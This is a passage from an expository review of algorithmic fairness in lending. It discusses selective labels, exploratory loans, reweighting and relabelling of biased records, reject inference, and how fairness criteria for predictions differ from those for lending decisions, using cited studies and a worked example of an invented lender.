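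In a loan test on German credit data with well-known fairness definitions, RobinHood produced fair policies that performed competitively with those of other methods. But its guarantee covers only chance error and relies on unbiased estimates. If a lender had deleted gender from the data or overlooked what its officers knew, the guarantee could apply to the wrong quantity. Guo and colleagues also object that RobinHood is hard to use on large datasets and may be too conservative. Their own method handles larger problems but lacks this guarantee.

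If the data include few loans to women, the algorithm will often return "No Solution Found", and the user must then decide what to do. A lender that kept its old policy would continue to discriminate because it lacked evidence that the policy itself had prevented it from collecting.

### Lending in order to learn

A lender can collect the missing evidence by approving some applicants whom it would otherwise refuse. Kilbertus and colleagues show why ordinary retraining may never do this. Suppose a bank approves everyone above a cut-off and repeatedly retrains its model on the resulting loans. Many learning programs change their decisions only when they make errors on the training data. Those data contain only approved applicants, so the errors can include approving a bad risk but never refusing a good one. If the bank starts out too strict and no update approves anyone whom the previous rule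 refused, it can't reach the best rule however long it continues. The proof covers only updates of this kind. A model that extrapolates beyond its data might, by luck, approve some people whom the previous rule refused.

The remedy is an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval. This restores overlap, so the lender can weight the exploratory loans to estimate the value of other rules. The chance can be small, and approving every hundredth applicant in a refused category would also work. If a computer makes the draw and officers can't override it, nothing they notice in an interview can affect who gets a loan, which also removes the problem of hidden information. One version approves everyone the model predicts will repay, since refusing them at random would be wasteful, and leaves only the others to chance.

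In simulations with a single score per applicant, exploring policies reached the best cut-off, while fixed rules stayed at a worse one. In one simulation, the good risks fell into two separate ranges of the score, and the fixed rules never identified the lower range. The test on real data concerned parole in Broward County, Florida, with rearrest within two years as the outcome. Fixed rules did slightly better at first, but exploring policies had better cumulative results after 100 of the 200 rounds. They also produced smaller differences in release rates between white and other offenders, although the test did not require this. However, the researchers treated the dataset as a complete record, although they say it probably had selective labels of its own.

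Exploring without a limit can produce many bad loans. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, cap the share of approved loans that go bad. Their method separates the kinds of applicant for whom the lender has enough past results from those for whom it doesn't. The lender uses a trained model to decide on the familiar kinds, with a stricter limit on bad loans than the overall cap, and approves some of the others by lottery. With a cap of 15% and a limit of 7.5% on familiar applicants, the lender can make nearly nine exploratory loans for every 100 ordinary ones. Even if every exploratory loan defaults, the total share of bad loans stays within the 15% cap. The lottery can also favour groups that are scarce in the past data.

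They tested this on German credit records, 31% of which were women's, counting a gain of 200 for each good loan and a loss of 500 for each bad one.

| Method | Revenue per round | Approved loans that went bad | Gap in approval rates between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues, with both fairness measures | 8,800 | 11% | 5 points |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | 9,700 | 24% | 11 points |
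| Fair model without exploration | 8,700 | 13% | 5 points |
| Model trained on complete outcome data | 9,700 | 15% | 15 points |

Bad loans made up less than half as large a share of approvals under the capped method as under the exploring policy, but the capped method earned hardly more than the model that didn't explore. The standard errors on revenue were between 2,700 and 5,400, so we can't rank the four by profit from these data. The dataset has only 1,000 entries, all for people who had received credit. On a larger dataset, with race as the sensitive attribute and an income above $50,000 standing in for creditworthiness, the capped method earned 74,100 per round, compared with 44,900 for the exploring policy and 71,100 for the model without exploration. In these tests, careful exploration seems to increase revenue, but only modestly.

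A lender's decisions also change its future applicants. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) simulated people with credit scores from 1 to 10. A person's score rose by one point after repayment, fell by one after a default, and stayed the same after a refusal. They aimed to keep the approval rates of creditworthy people in two groups within five percentage points of each other. A lender that measures this gap only among the people it approved will always find a gap of zero, because all of them were approved.

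The new method fills in the missing repayment results with predictions. These predictions can be wrong, and errors matter more for a group that the lender refuses more often. The method therefore aims for a measured gap half the permitted size. It also penalizes policies whose refused applicants are very different from the approved ones, which encourages the lender to approve some uncertain cases.

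A program that only maximized profit left a gap of 38 points. Three existing methods for limiting unfairness, which measured it among approved applicants, left gaps of 30 to 41. The new method reduced the gap to 3 points according to the results table, or 5 according to the text. It also reduced the lender's profit. From a starting balance of 1,000, the lender averaged 1,246 with the new method and 1,625 with the profit-maximizing program. Much of the reduction came from the fairness requirement, since a comparison program that could see everyone's true creditworthiness averaged only 1,157. The method also trained on 500,000 simulated steps. No bank could experiment on that scale, and Valdrighi and colleagues leave a version that learns from historical records to future work.

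### Who pays for exploratory loans

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out the most profitable way to lend to one kind of applicant whose repayment rate is unknown. A lender that values future profits less than present ones should be lenient at first, lending even when its estimate of the repayment rate is somewhat below break-even, because if the true rate turns out to be above break-even, it can profit from these applicants for years. It should become stricter as results come in. If the estimate falls far enough, it should stop lending to these applicants, and it never starts again because it gets no new results. An unlucky run of early defaults could therefore permanently shut out creditworthy women, even if the lender has no prejudice and explores exactly as much as its profits justify. Only a lender that gives the distant future as much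 weight as the present should always keep approving some applicants.

Whether exploration benefits borrowers is harder to determine. An exploratory loan to one of the invented lender's low-income women benefits both parties on average, by 2.5 for the lender and 4 for her. But the lender explores because it doesn't know these figures. If it makes 20 exploratory loans to people who repay only 60% of the time, 12 repay and 8 default. The lender loses 200, and the borrowers lose 120 in total. A cap on bad loans limits the lender's losses but does little for the eight people who default. Wei notes that a default may also damage a borrower's creditworthiness, which could prevent them from getting later loans. All these studies rely on theory, simulation or existing datasets, so they can't show how often exploration would harm real borrowers.

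The people most exposed to this risk are those whom the old policy refused most often, because the lender knows least about them. They also have the most to gain, since without exploration the creditworthy among them may never get a loan. The argument for exploring is therefore strongest where the lender has good reason to think it was too strict, as with the low-income women. Smaller exploratory loans would limit the harm from a default, but the lender would also learn less from them. Under the consistency assumption, a borrower's record of repaying a small loan is evidence about small loans, and she might be unable to repay a large one.

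## Why the bias is hard to remove from historical data

Exploratory lending costs money and takes time, so a lender may prefer to repair the records it already has. Some repairs change the labels, meaning the answers a program learns to predict, and others change how much each record counts. All of them require an assumption about what the records would have contained without discrimination, and a lender can't check that assumption against the records.

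### Relabelling and reweighting past decisions

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) develops methods for repairing records in which the label is the past decision. These methods are meant to give men and women the same approval rate in the training data without changing the total number of approvals.

Relabelling, which they call massaging, changes some of the decisions. A program first scores applicants by how closely they resemble people whom the lender approved. It then marks the highest-scoring refused women as approved, and the same number of the lowest-scoring approved men as refused, until the two approval rates match. The number of changes in each direction is

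M = d × (number of women × number of men) / number of applicants,

where d is the gap in approval rates. The invented lender approved 30% of 400 women and 77% of 600 men, so M is 0.467 × 240 = 112. After the changes, both approval rates are 58%.

Reweighting keeps the recorded decisions but gives each record a weight based on the applicant's gender and whether the lender approved them. The weight is the share of records that combination would have if gender and approval were unrelated, divided by its actual share. Women are 40% of the applicants and the lender approved 58% of everyone, so approved women should make up 23.2% of the records. They make up only 12%, so each gets a weight of 1.93. Refused women get 0.6, approved men 0.76 and refused men 1.8. These weights balance approval rates between women and men but, unlike propensity weights, don't make borrowers represent refused applicants.

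A decision rule can be unbalanced even when it is learned from balanced records. Reweighting raises approvals from 20% to 45% of the total weight for low-income women, but refusals still make up the majority. A program that must answer yes or no and tries to match the labels therefore refuses all low-income women and approves only people with high incomes. Relabelling leads to the same rule.

The failure is unusually complete in the invented data because they have only two income levels. Kamiran and Calders did better on US census data, predicting who earned over $50,000. A standard program predicted this 16.5 percentage points more often for men than for women. A variant of reweighting that duplicates or drops borderline records cut the gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Deleting the gender column left the gap at 16.7 points. In Dutch census data, deleting the column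 roughly halved the gap, from 34.9 to 17.9 points.

Neither repair uses repayment data. Both correct the data just enough to make approval rates equal, which isn't necessarily the right amount. The correction is too small for the invented lender, which refused 280 women from groups that were profitable on average but would relabel only 112. In other cases it may be too large. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders object that such methods remove the whole gap even when other features, such as education, explain part of it. If the invented lender had approved women at the same rates as men with the same income, it would have approved 60% of the women, so income accounts for 17 points of the 47-point gap. Whether to correct those 17 points depends on why the women's incomes were lower, which the lender's files don't record.

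### Different histories behind the same records

Suppose loan officers assessed 100 men and 100 women and marked 60 men and 40 women as creditworthy. Suppose also that the men's labels are all correct. At least three histories could have produced the women's labels.

| Women who were truly creditworthy | Creditworthy women whom officers marked as bad risks | Women marked creditworthy | Labels to correct |
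|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The lender's records would be the same under each of these histories, so analyzing them can't reveal which one occurred. In statistical terms, the size of the bias is not identified. A million more assessments by the same officers wouldn't help. Adding features such as income wouldn't either, because the same question would remain among women with the same income.

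A lender that equalizes the groups would relabel 20 women as creditworthy, which is correct only if 60 actually were. If the true number was 40, the lender would mark 20 bad risks as good ones, and some of these women might take loans they couldn't repay. If it was 80, 20 creditworthy women would still be mislabelled. To find out which number is right, the lender needs evidence from outside the records, such as an experiment like the Chilean one or loans made by lottery.

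Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, use assumptions in place of that evidence. They assume that the recorded labels are a biased version of unbiased labels that satisfy whatever fairness requirement the user has chosen. They also assume that the people who assigned the labels were trying to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the unbiased ones as the amount of bias allows.

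If the chosen requirement is equal approval rates, these assumptions imply that bias multiplies every woman's odds of a favourable label by the same factor. If that factor is one quarter, a woman whose unbiased chance of approval was 50% would have had a recorded chance of 20%, and one whose unbiased chance was 86% would have had a recorded chance of 60%. A program can undo this by reweighting the data. It trains a model, measures the gap in approval rates between the groups, gives more weight to women's favourable labels and less to their unfavourable ones, and repeats these steps until the gap closes. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the biased labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the unbiased ones, although for a slightly different mix of people.

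The researchers tested the method on images of handwritten digits because the true labels are known. They changed the labels of a random fifth of the training images to "2". An ordinary program trained on these labels classified 88% of the test images correctly, compared with 96% for the new method and 98% for a program trained on the true labels. But the researchers had told the method that a tenth of the digits should be 2s, and a lender doesn't have a similar figure for the share of women who are creditworthy. On German credit data, with age as the sensitive attribute, the method cut the measured unfairness from 7.7 points to 1.4, while the error rate rose from 24.9% to 25.2%. The error rate was measured against the recorded labels, so the test can't show whether the correction brought the model closer to the truth.

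### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

A lender that trains on repayment has a different problem, since it has no labels for the people it refused. Credit scorers use the term reject inference for filling in these labels. In a simple version, the lender fits a model to its borrowers, uses it to predict how the refused applicants would have repaid, and retrains on both groups. If the two groups differ only in recorded features, the predictions may be sound, but they add no new evidence. If the groups differ in something that only the loan officers saw, retraining repeats the original model's mistake on a larger dataset. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind reject inference in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

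Historical lending data can lack repayment outcomes for most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 applications to the US lender LendingClub, which made 53,367 loans and refused 337,277 applications. About 16% of the loans defaulted. Without assumptions about the refused applicants, the default rate across all applicants could be anywhere from 2% to 89%. The two groups' recorded features also aren't directly comparable. For a refused applicant, the loan amount is what the person asked for, while for a borrower it may be a lower figure that the credit department set.

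A more sophisticated approach uses a shadow variable, a feature that predicts repayment but had no influence on approval among people with the same other features and the same repayment outcome. A lender that had one could compare borrowers with all applicants on this feature and work out how strongly approval had depended on the outcome. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examined a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either. Most lenders face the same obstacle, because they select borrowers using the features that predict repayment, and a feature used for selection doesn't qualify.

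### Fair to borrowers but unfair to applicants

Another option is to leave the records alone and require the new model to be fair. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show that a model can meet this requirement on the lender's records and still be unfair to the people who apply. They focus on equal opportunity, which requires that creditworthy people have the same chance of approval in every group. A standard way to achieve it is to give each group its own cut-off on the model's score. But the lender can set those cut-offs only from data on people whose repayment it has seen.

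Suppose 100 women and 100 men are creditworthy, and half of each group have high scores and half have middling scores. The old lender approved everyone with a high score, plus 40 of the 50 men with middling scores but only 10 of the 50 women. Its files therefore contain 90 creditworthy men and 60 creditworthy women, and the women have better scores on average because the lender demanded more of them.

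A new rule approves women only if they have high scores. In the files, that is 50 of the 60 creditworthy women, or 83%. The rule approves creditworthy men at the same rate, 75 of 90, by accepting all those with high scores and five in eight of those with middling scores. The rule is perfectly fair on the files by this measure, but among all creditworthy applicants it approves 50% of the women and 81% of the men.

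Kallus and Zhou prove a general version. Write Δ for the change in a group's approval rate among creditworthy people when we move from the files to all applicants. For a rule that is fair on the files, the remaining unfairness is

Δ(men) − Δ(women).

In this example, the difference is −2 − (−33), or 31 points. Even if each score were an exact estimate of repayment, the cut-offs would still be unfair because the lender set them using an unrepresentative group of women.

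The adjustment would work if the old lender had refused women at the same rate whatever their scores, because the creditworthy women in its files would then be typical of creditworthy women in general. Which group is disadvantaged can also depend on which records are missing. In data on credit card holders, Kallus and Zhou treated the cardholders as the whole population and hid the tenth with the lowest incomes. Over a range of cut-offs, rules that were fair on the remaining records disadvantaged younger people. When they instead hid the tenth with the lowest income per dependant, such rules disadvantaged older people.

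Their main experiment used records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which allowed police to stop and search people in the street. They trained a model to predict whether a person suspected of carrying a weapon had one, then made two adjusted versions. One equalized the share of innocent people whom the model would wrongly select for a search. The other also equalized the share of guilty people whom it would miss. To estimate what would happen across the city, they reweighted the records to match the census population by race and police precinct.

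| Innocent people wrongly selected | Equal for the innocent | Equal for the innocent and the guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Every group, in the police records | 11% | 14% |
| White, citywide | 11% | 15% |
| Black, citywide | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic, citywide | 15% | 19% |
| Other, citywide | 16% | 17% |
| White Hispanic, citywide | 20% | 22% |

After the first adjustment, innocent white Hispanic people would face almost twice the risk of a wrongful search that innocent white people faced. The citywide figures depend on the strong assumption that people stopped in a precinct resemble other residents of the same race there in every other recorded feature. Those features include the officers' reasons for suspicion, which are probably less common among people who were not stopped.

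A lender can correct the problem more easily than the police can, because it usually has data on the applicants it refused. It can use propensity scores to reweight its borrowers so that they resemble all applicants, and then set the cut-offs. This works only if loan officers based their decisions solely on information in the application files.

### When prejudice makes the model more lenient

If officers did rely on unrecorded information, their prejudice can have the opposite effect. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, analyse a decision-maker who holds one group to a higher standard and also uses information missing from the data. As the prejudice gets worse, a model trained on the resulting outcomes becomes more favourable to that group, an effect they call bias reversal.

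Suppose that loan officers can use interviews to divide low-income women into three equal groups, with repayment chances of 95%, 85% and 75%, but the files don't record the groups. Officers who apply the break-even standard of 80% approve the first two groups, and 90% of their loans are repaid. Prejudiced officers who require 90% from women approve only the first group, and 95% of their loans are repaid. The true average for all low-income women is 85%. A model trained on the first officers' loans would overestimate this average by 5 percentage points, while a model trained on the prejudiced officers' loans would overestimate it by 10, an error that favours women.

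This result and Kallus and Zhou's both depend on the fact that women who passed a stricter test look better on file than women in general. The effect varies with how the lender uses the files. If it applies one cut-off for predicted repayment to everyone, overestimating women's repayment gets more of them approved. If it sets a separate cut-off for women so that a fixed share of the creditworthy women on file pass, that cut-off is higher because the women on file are stronger candidates than women in general.

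Bias reversal disappears if the label is the past decision, or if the lender counts every refused applicant as a default. Counting refusals as defaults would put the invented lender's repayment rate at 17% for low-income women and 38% for low-income men, although the women are more likely to repay. Removing gender from the model can also change the direction of the bias, as it did for the invented lender.

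Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on over 350,000 stop-and-frisk searches. They deleted some searches to imitate more or less prejudiced police, and hid the officers' stated reasons from the models. As the simulated prejudice increased, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while a model that predicted whom the police would search placed more. The theory assumes that the outcomes are accurate, so it wouldn't cover officers who planted evidence or lenders whose terms caused defaults. It compares models trained under more and less prejudice, but doesn't establish that either treats people fairly.

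We also can't count on lenders to prefer the model that reverses the bias. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022), a theoretical follow-up, finds that a firm does better on average with that model if past discrimination was mild, but with the model that copies the bias if it was severe.

### When a fairness requirement recovers the best rule

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) finds that when training data are biased, a fairness requirement may move a model closer to the truth, even though such requirements are often assumed to reduce accuracy.

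In one model of this bias, the same share of each group is qualified, and the best possible rule makes errors at the same rate in both. The bias removes some qualified members of the disadvantaged group from the data, marks others as unqualified, or both. It can also remove unqualified members. A program that minimizes recorded errors may then refuse the whole group. Equal opportunity prevents this, because the program would have to refuse everyone in the other group too and would make many more errors. If the disadvantaged group is no more than a third of the population and the best rule errs less than a quarter of the time, the requirement recovers the best rule however strong the bias is, unless it removes or mislabels everyone. When the groups are equal in size, which is closer to the case of gender, very heavy mislabelling can make the requirement fail.

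Choosing the right correction depends on knowing the kind of bias. Reweighting recovers the best rule if people are only missing from the records or only mislabelled, but it can fail when both happen. Suppose 20 of 80 women are qualified, the same share as among men. The records omit two thirds of the others, leaving 20 unqualified women, and mark half of the qualified women as unqualified. The file now contains 40 women, ten of them marked qualified. The share is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing. But measured against the recorded labels, the best rule and a rule that refuses every woman each make ten errors, so a program that minimizes errors could choose either.

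The result depends on the groups having equal shares of qualified people and on bias affecting those people at random, regardless of their other features. The second condition resembles the flat refusal rate under which Kallus and Zhou found no remaining unfairness. The invented lender violates this condition because it refused low-income women far more often than high-income women. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and other families of rules, but the most accurate rule must still satisfy the fairness requirement from the start, which a lender can't verify from biased records.

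### Recent tests on credit data

Tests on real loans seldom settle which repair works, because they seldom include outcomes for refused applicants. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested reweighting on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The disadvantaged group was defined by ethnicity and socioeconomic status. Its rate of favourable decisions was 67% of the other applicants' rate under a simple model without sensitive attributes, and 58% under a neural network. Reweighting raised the ratio to 85% and lowered AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks good risks above bad ones, by 1.1 points. That loss is small, but the study reports a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%, so its figures probably describe only people who had received loans.

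*The more the merrier* (2025) found a smaller benefit in a credit-scoring simulation, where reweighting alone made the results only slightly fairer. Fairness is easier to measure in a simulation because it can supply every applicant's outcome, but real refusals may not follow the same pattern.

*AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of loans to small Malaysian firms, examined refused applicants. A model built on approved firms classified 256 of 264 refused firms as high risk and the other eight as medium risk. The study concludes that the refusals reflected genuine credit risk, but nobody observed whether these firms would have repaid. If the lender had wrongly refused a certain kind of firm, the model would have had few or no examples showing that such firms were safe.

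### What learning the policy directly avoids

Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, proposes learning decisions directly instead of training predictive models, because outcomes often become visible only after a particular decision. For the invented lender, a policy learner uses past refusals to calculate propensities, not as correct answers, so it doesn't need to decide how many of the 280 refused women to relabel. It estimates what loans to women like them would earn, provided that the lender made some such loans and recorded everything its officers relied on.

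Bias remains in the features and outcomes, so a policy learner that correctly predicts how an underpaid woman would repay a loan can still pass on the effect of her employer's discrimination.

Biased outcomes can reinforce themselves. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a lender that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate. The rate can affect whether the borrower repays, and the lender then uses the result to train its next model. If a lender charges women more, a policy learned from its loans can correctly estimate the value of lending to women at the higher rate. But to learn how women would repay on the men's terms, the lender would have to offer them those terms.

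## How fair decisions differ from fair predictions

A lender that learns a policy directly still has to define what makes the policy fair. Most definitions of fairness come from research on predictions, and they apply to decisions only under conditions that lending rarely meets.

### The standard criteria for predictions

Let R be 1 for an applicant who would repay a loan and 0 for one who would default. R̂ is the program's yes-or-no prediction of R, and S is gender as before. Demographic parity means equal positive rates, so the program must predict repayment for the same share of women and men:

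Pr(R̂ = 1 | S = woman) = Pr(R̂ = 1 | S = man).

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a program could satisfy this by choosing the men carefully and the women at random. If women and men repay at different rates, the criterion also rules out a program that is right about everybody. They propose equalized odds, which compares only people with the same true outcome:

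Pr(R̂ = 1 | R = r, S = woman) = Pr(R̂ = 1 | R = r, S = man), for r = 0 and r = 1.

This means equal error rates. The program must be equally likely to overlook a good borrower in both groups, and equally likely to mistake a bad risk for a good one. A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only the people who would repay:

Pr(R̂ = 1 | R = 1, S = woman) = Pr(R̂ = 1 | R = 1, S = man).

Calibration starts from the prediction instead of the outcome. If p is the program's estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying, women and men with the same p should repay equally often:

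Pr(R = 1 | p, S = woman) = Pr(R = 1 | p, S = man).

These criteria conflict when repayment rates differ. Among the invented lender's applicants, 350 of the 400 women (87.5%) and 510 of the 600 men (85%) would repay. Suppose a program satisfies equalized odds by predicting repayment for 90% of the people who would repay and 40% of those who would default. It then predicts repayment for 83.8% of the women and 82.5% of the men, because a larger share of the women would repay, and this violates demographic parity. Of the people it predicts will repay, 94.0% of the women and 92.7% of the men do, which violates calibration. The gaps are small because the two repayment rates are close, and they grow as the rates move apart.

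A yes-or-no program can avoid the conflict between fairness criteria only in extreme cases. It satisfies both equalized odds and calibration if it makes no errors, and it can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds if its predictions are unrelated to repayment. In *Just Machines*, Castro credits three papers from 2016 and 2017 with showing that calibration and equal accuracy across groups are often incompatible.

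Hardt and colleagues measured what each criterion would cost a lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and race as the sensitive attribute. Their hypothetical lender broke even at a repayment rate of 82% and could set a different cut-off for each race. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit because the lender had to judge every group as inaccurately as the group for which the scores worked worst. With a single cut-off, among people who would not have defaulted, black people were much less likely to qualify than white people.

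The paper calls each of these lending rules a "predictor", although it compares who gets a loan. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, point out that this is common. Some researchers define fairness criteria for predictions and others define the same criteria for decisions, as if each prediction could lead to only one decision.

### The same predictions with different decisions

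Even if the invented lender knows every applicant's true chance of repaying, it needs a cut-off. Scantamburlo and colleagues derive the most profitable one from three amounts: the profit α on a repaid loan, the loss β on a default, and the profit γ that the bank could make by using the money elsewhere. The bank should lend if

p > (β + γ)/(α + β).

With α = 10, β = 40 and γ = 0, the cut-off is the familiar 80%. The lender approves all the women but only 67% of the men, which violates demographic parity. Among people who would repay, it approves all the women but only 71% of the men (360 of 510), which violates equal opportunity. Yet the predictions for this group hardly favour women, with an average predicted chance of repaying of 88% for women and 86% for men. The cut-off turns this two-point difference in predictions into a 29-point difference in approvals, because low-income men have a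 predicted chance of 75%, just below the cut-off.

The next table changes only the lender's loss on a default. The predictions stay the same throughout.

| Loss on a default | Cut-off | Women approved | Men approved | Approved among women who would repay | Approved among men who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 71% |
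| 60 | 86% | 25% | 67% | 27% | 71% |
| 100 | 91% | 25% | 0% | 27% | 0% |

With a loss of 20, the decisions satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. At 40 they favour women, at 60 they favour men, and at 100 they favour women again. An auditor who examined only the predictions could not tell these lenders apart. Costs unrelated to the applicants can also change the decisions. If the bank finds another investment that earns 3 per loan forgone, the cut-off rises from 80% to 86%, and the bank stops lending to low-income women, whose loans earn 2.5 each.

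Yes-or-no predictions are even less useful to a lender. Every applicant in the example is more likely to repay than to default, so a program trained for accuracy predicts repayment for all 1,000 and is correct for 860 of them. Its predictions satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds, but a lender that followed them would approve everyone and earn 3.00 per applicant instead of 3.50. Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that a modeller who doesn't know the lender's costs should supply probabilities.

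Even a lender that knows the true probabilities does not know who will repay. If it did, it would approve exactly the 350 women and 510 men who would repay, however much it lost on a default, and equal opportunity would hold automatically. Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that much of the research on fairness assumes something close to this knowledge, while in lending even the best model leaves real uncertainty.

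### What a decision adds

A fairness criterion for predictions compares a program's output with the recorded labels. If the label is the past decision, a program that copied the old lender exactly would satisfy equalized odds, although its decisions would be just as discriminatory. *Pragmatic Fairness* (Gultchin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between fair predictions and fair policies with college admissions. A fair prediction system matches past admissions, subject to some condition on group membership. A fair policy chooses admissions for their effects on outcomes such as students' later academic or economic success, and the condition can apply to those outcomes.

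Some difficulties remain even when the labels are correct. Hardt and colleagues describe two lenders whose scores have exactly the same statistical relationship to group membership and repayment. One lender adjusts its scores using group membership or a stand-in, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. The other uses only wealth, which directly determines repayment but is unequally distributed. Many people would judge these lenders differently, but no test based only on scores, repayment and group membership can distinguish them.

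Decisions can also change the outcome that a fairness criterion refers to. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, compare diabetes screening with college admissions. A patient either has diabetes or doesn't, whatever the doctor decides about a test. But an applicant might graduate only if the college admits her, or she might graduate from another college if it refuses her. A fairness criterion for admissions therefore has to specify which potential outcome it uses.

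One criterion that does so, counterfactual predictive parity, requires that the same share of refused applicants in each group would have succeeded if accepted. The invented lender's historical policy fails this criterion, since 86% of the women it refused would have repaid, compared with 79% of the men. But the lender can't calculate those figures directly from its records, because they depend on the missing Y(1).

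A budget often limits decisions but not predictions. A program can predict that all 1,000 applicants will repay, but a lender with money for only 500 loans has to choose among them. The most profitable choice is to lend to everyone with a high income, which means 25% of the women and 67% of the men. The 300 low-income women then get no loans, although they are still predicted to repay and each loan would be profitable on average. The available actions also limit a policy. Gultchin and colleagues give the example of a company that wants more job applications from under-represented groups. It can't change applicants' cultural preferences for certain industries, but it can choose where to recruit.

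The same decision can be worth different amounts to different people. A loan is worth 8 on average to a high-income woman and nothing to a low-income man, yet demographic parity counts both approvals equally. Error rates don't capture the difference either. At the 80% cut-off, the lender approves all 50 women who would default and 40 of the 90 men who would. Equalized odds counts this as an advantage for women, although each approved borrower who defaults loses 30.

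### When fair predictions are enough

Fair predictions and fair decisions coincide if three conditions hold. The decision-maker must always act on a given prediction the same way for both groups, for example by approving exactly the people the program expects to repay. The labels must be accurate, cover everyone, and not depend on the decision. If fairness is about benefits as well as approvals, people with the same outcome must also gain equally from the same decision. R̂ and the decision are then interchangeable in all the yes-or-no formulas. Software that sorts pictures of cats and dogs nearly meets these conditions. Lending does not, because a lender's costs change, its records omit the outcomes of refused applicants, and its customers benefit unequally.

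If a lender knows the true chances of repayment, the most profitable policy that satisfies demographic parity or equal opportunity sets a cut-off for each group and, if necessary, uses a lottery for people exactly at the cut-off. The lender can therefore make its predictions as accurate as possible and deal with fairness afterwards, when it sets the cut-offs. But Kilbertus and colleagues warn that the two stages are hard to separate once past decisions determine which outcomes the lender sees.

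### Two jobs or one

Beigang (2022) argues in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* that researchers have been looking for one criterion to solve two problems. In his loan example, a model estimates that a woman who earns $35,000 and has never paid late has a 14.8% chance of default. A separate decision function grants a loan to anyone whose estimated chance of default is below 30%. The model is unfair if its errors are systematically worse for one group, while the decision function is unfair if it distributes a good wrongly, and what counts as wrong depends on the good.

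He tests this on two small invented datasets. In one, a program decides whom the police should monitor using only people's neighbourhoods. Two of the four white people and two of the four non-white people commit crimes, but the program selects one white person and three non-white people. The predictions are at fault here, so they need to be improved. In the other, a university admits applicants whom a model expects to succeed, and the model is equally accurate for students with and without dyslexia. The university admits one of the four dyslexic applicants and two of the four others. If dyslexia shouldn't affect a person's chance of a place, better predictions won't help, and the university has to change its decision rule, perhaps by using separate cut-offs for the two groups.

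Beigang uses this distinction to answer several well-known objections. Hardt and colleagues reject demographic parity because a perfect predictor may violate it. Beigang replies that demographic parity is not a sensible requirement for predictions but may be one for distributing certain goods. He answers an objection to equalized odds similarly. Suppose a university's student loans satisfy equalized odds and one creditworthy student turns hers down. Restoring equalized odds might require withdrawing loans from students in other groups, which seems absurd. If equalized odds applies only to the predictions, the university doesn't have to withdraw any loans, because the student's choice doesn't affect the predictions' accuracy.

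This works less well for the invented lender. Beigang's test of a decision function assumes perfectly accurate predictions. With such predictions, the lender would approve 87.5% of women and 85% of men, but it actually approves 100% of women and 67% of men. Most of that gap comes from applying a cut-off to uncertain predictions, so a test of the predictions alone and a test that assumes perfect predictions could both miss it.

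Scantamburlo and colleagues distinguish the modeller, who produces the predictions and may work for a different company, from the decision-maker, such as a bank manager, who uses them and is responsible for the results. The decision-maker has to tell the modeller what to predict and which groups matter. The modeller has to supply calibrated probabilities and a measure of the model's performance. If the decisions must be fair, the modeller also has to check calibration separately for women and men and report how the scores are distributed within each group. A bank that buys a model without this information can't work out which pairs of cut-offs would satisfy its fairness requirement, or what they would cost.

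Repairing the training data or building fairness into the model makes the modeller responsible for fairness. This works only if the lender commits to a decision rule in advance. If the lender later raises its cut-off because defaults have become more expensive, its decisions may no longer be fair.

*On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) argues that predictive models must meet their own standards of justice, separate from those for decisions, and that machine-learning engineers are the right people to apply these standards. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, takes the opposite view and goes further than Scantamburlo and colleagues. He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship to what happens to people, so its harms have to be studied in the organisation that uses it. For lending, the table of losses supports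 focusing mainly on the decision. But the modeller's choices still matter, because a lender can't correct for errors it doesn't know about.

### How equal error rates can do harm

In the original version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that equalizing error rates can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. When groups have different distributions of risk, accurate predictions normally produce different error rates. To equalize them, a lender may have to treat some low-risk applicants as high-risk and some high-risk applicants as low-risk.

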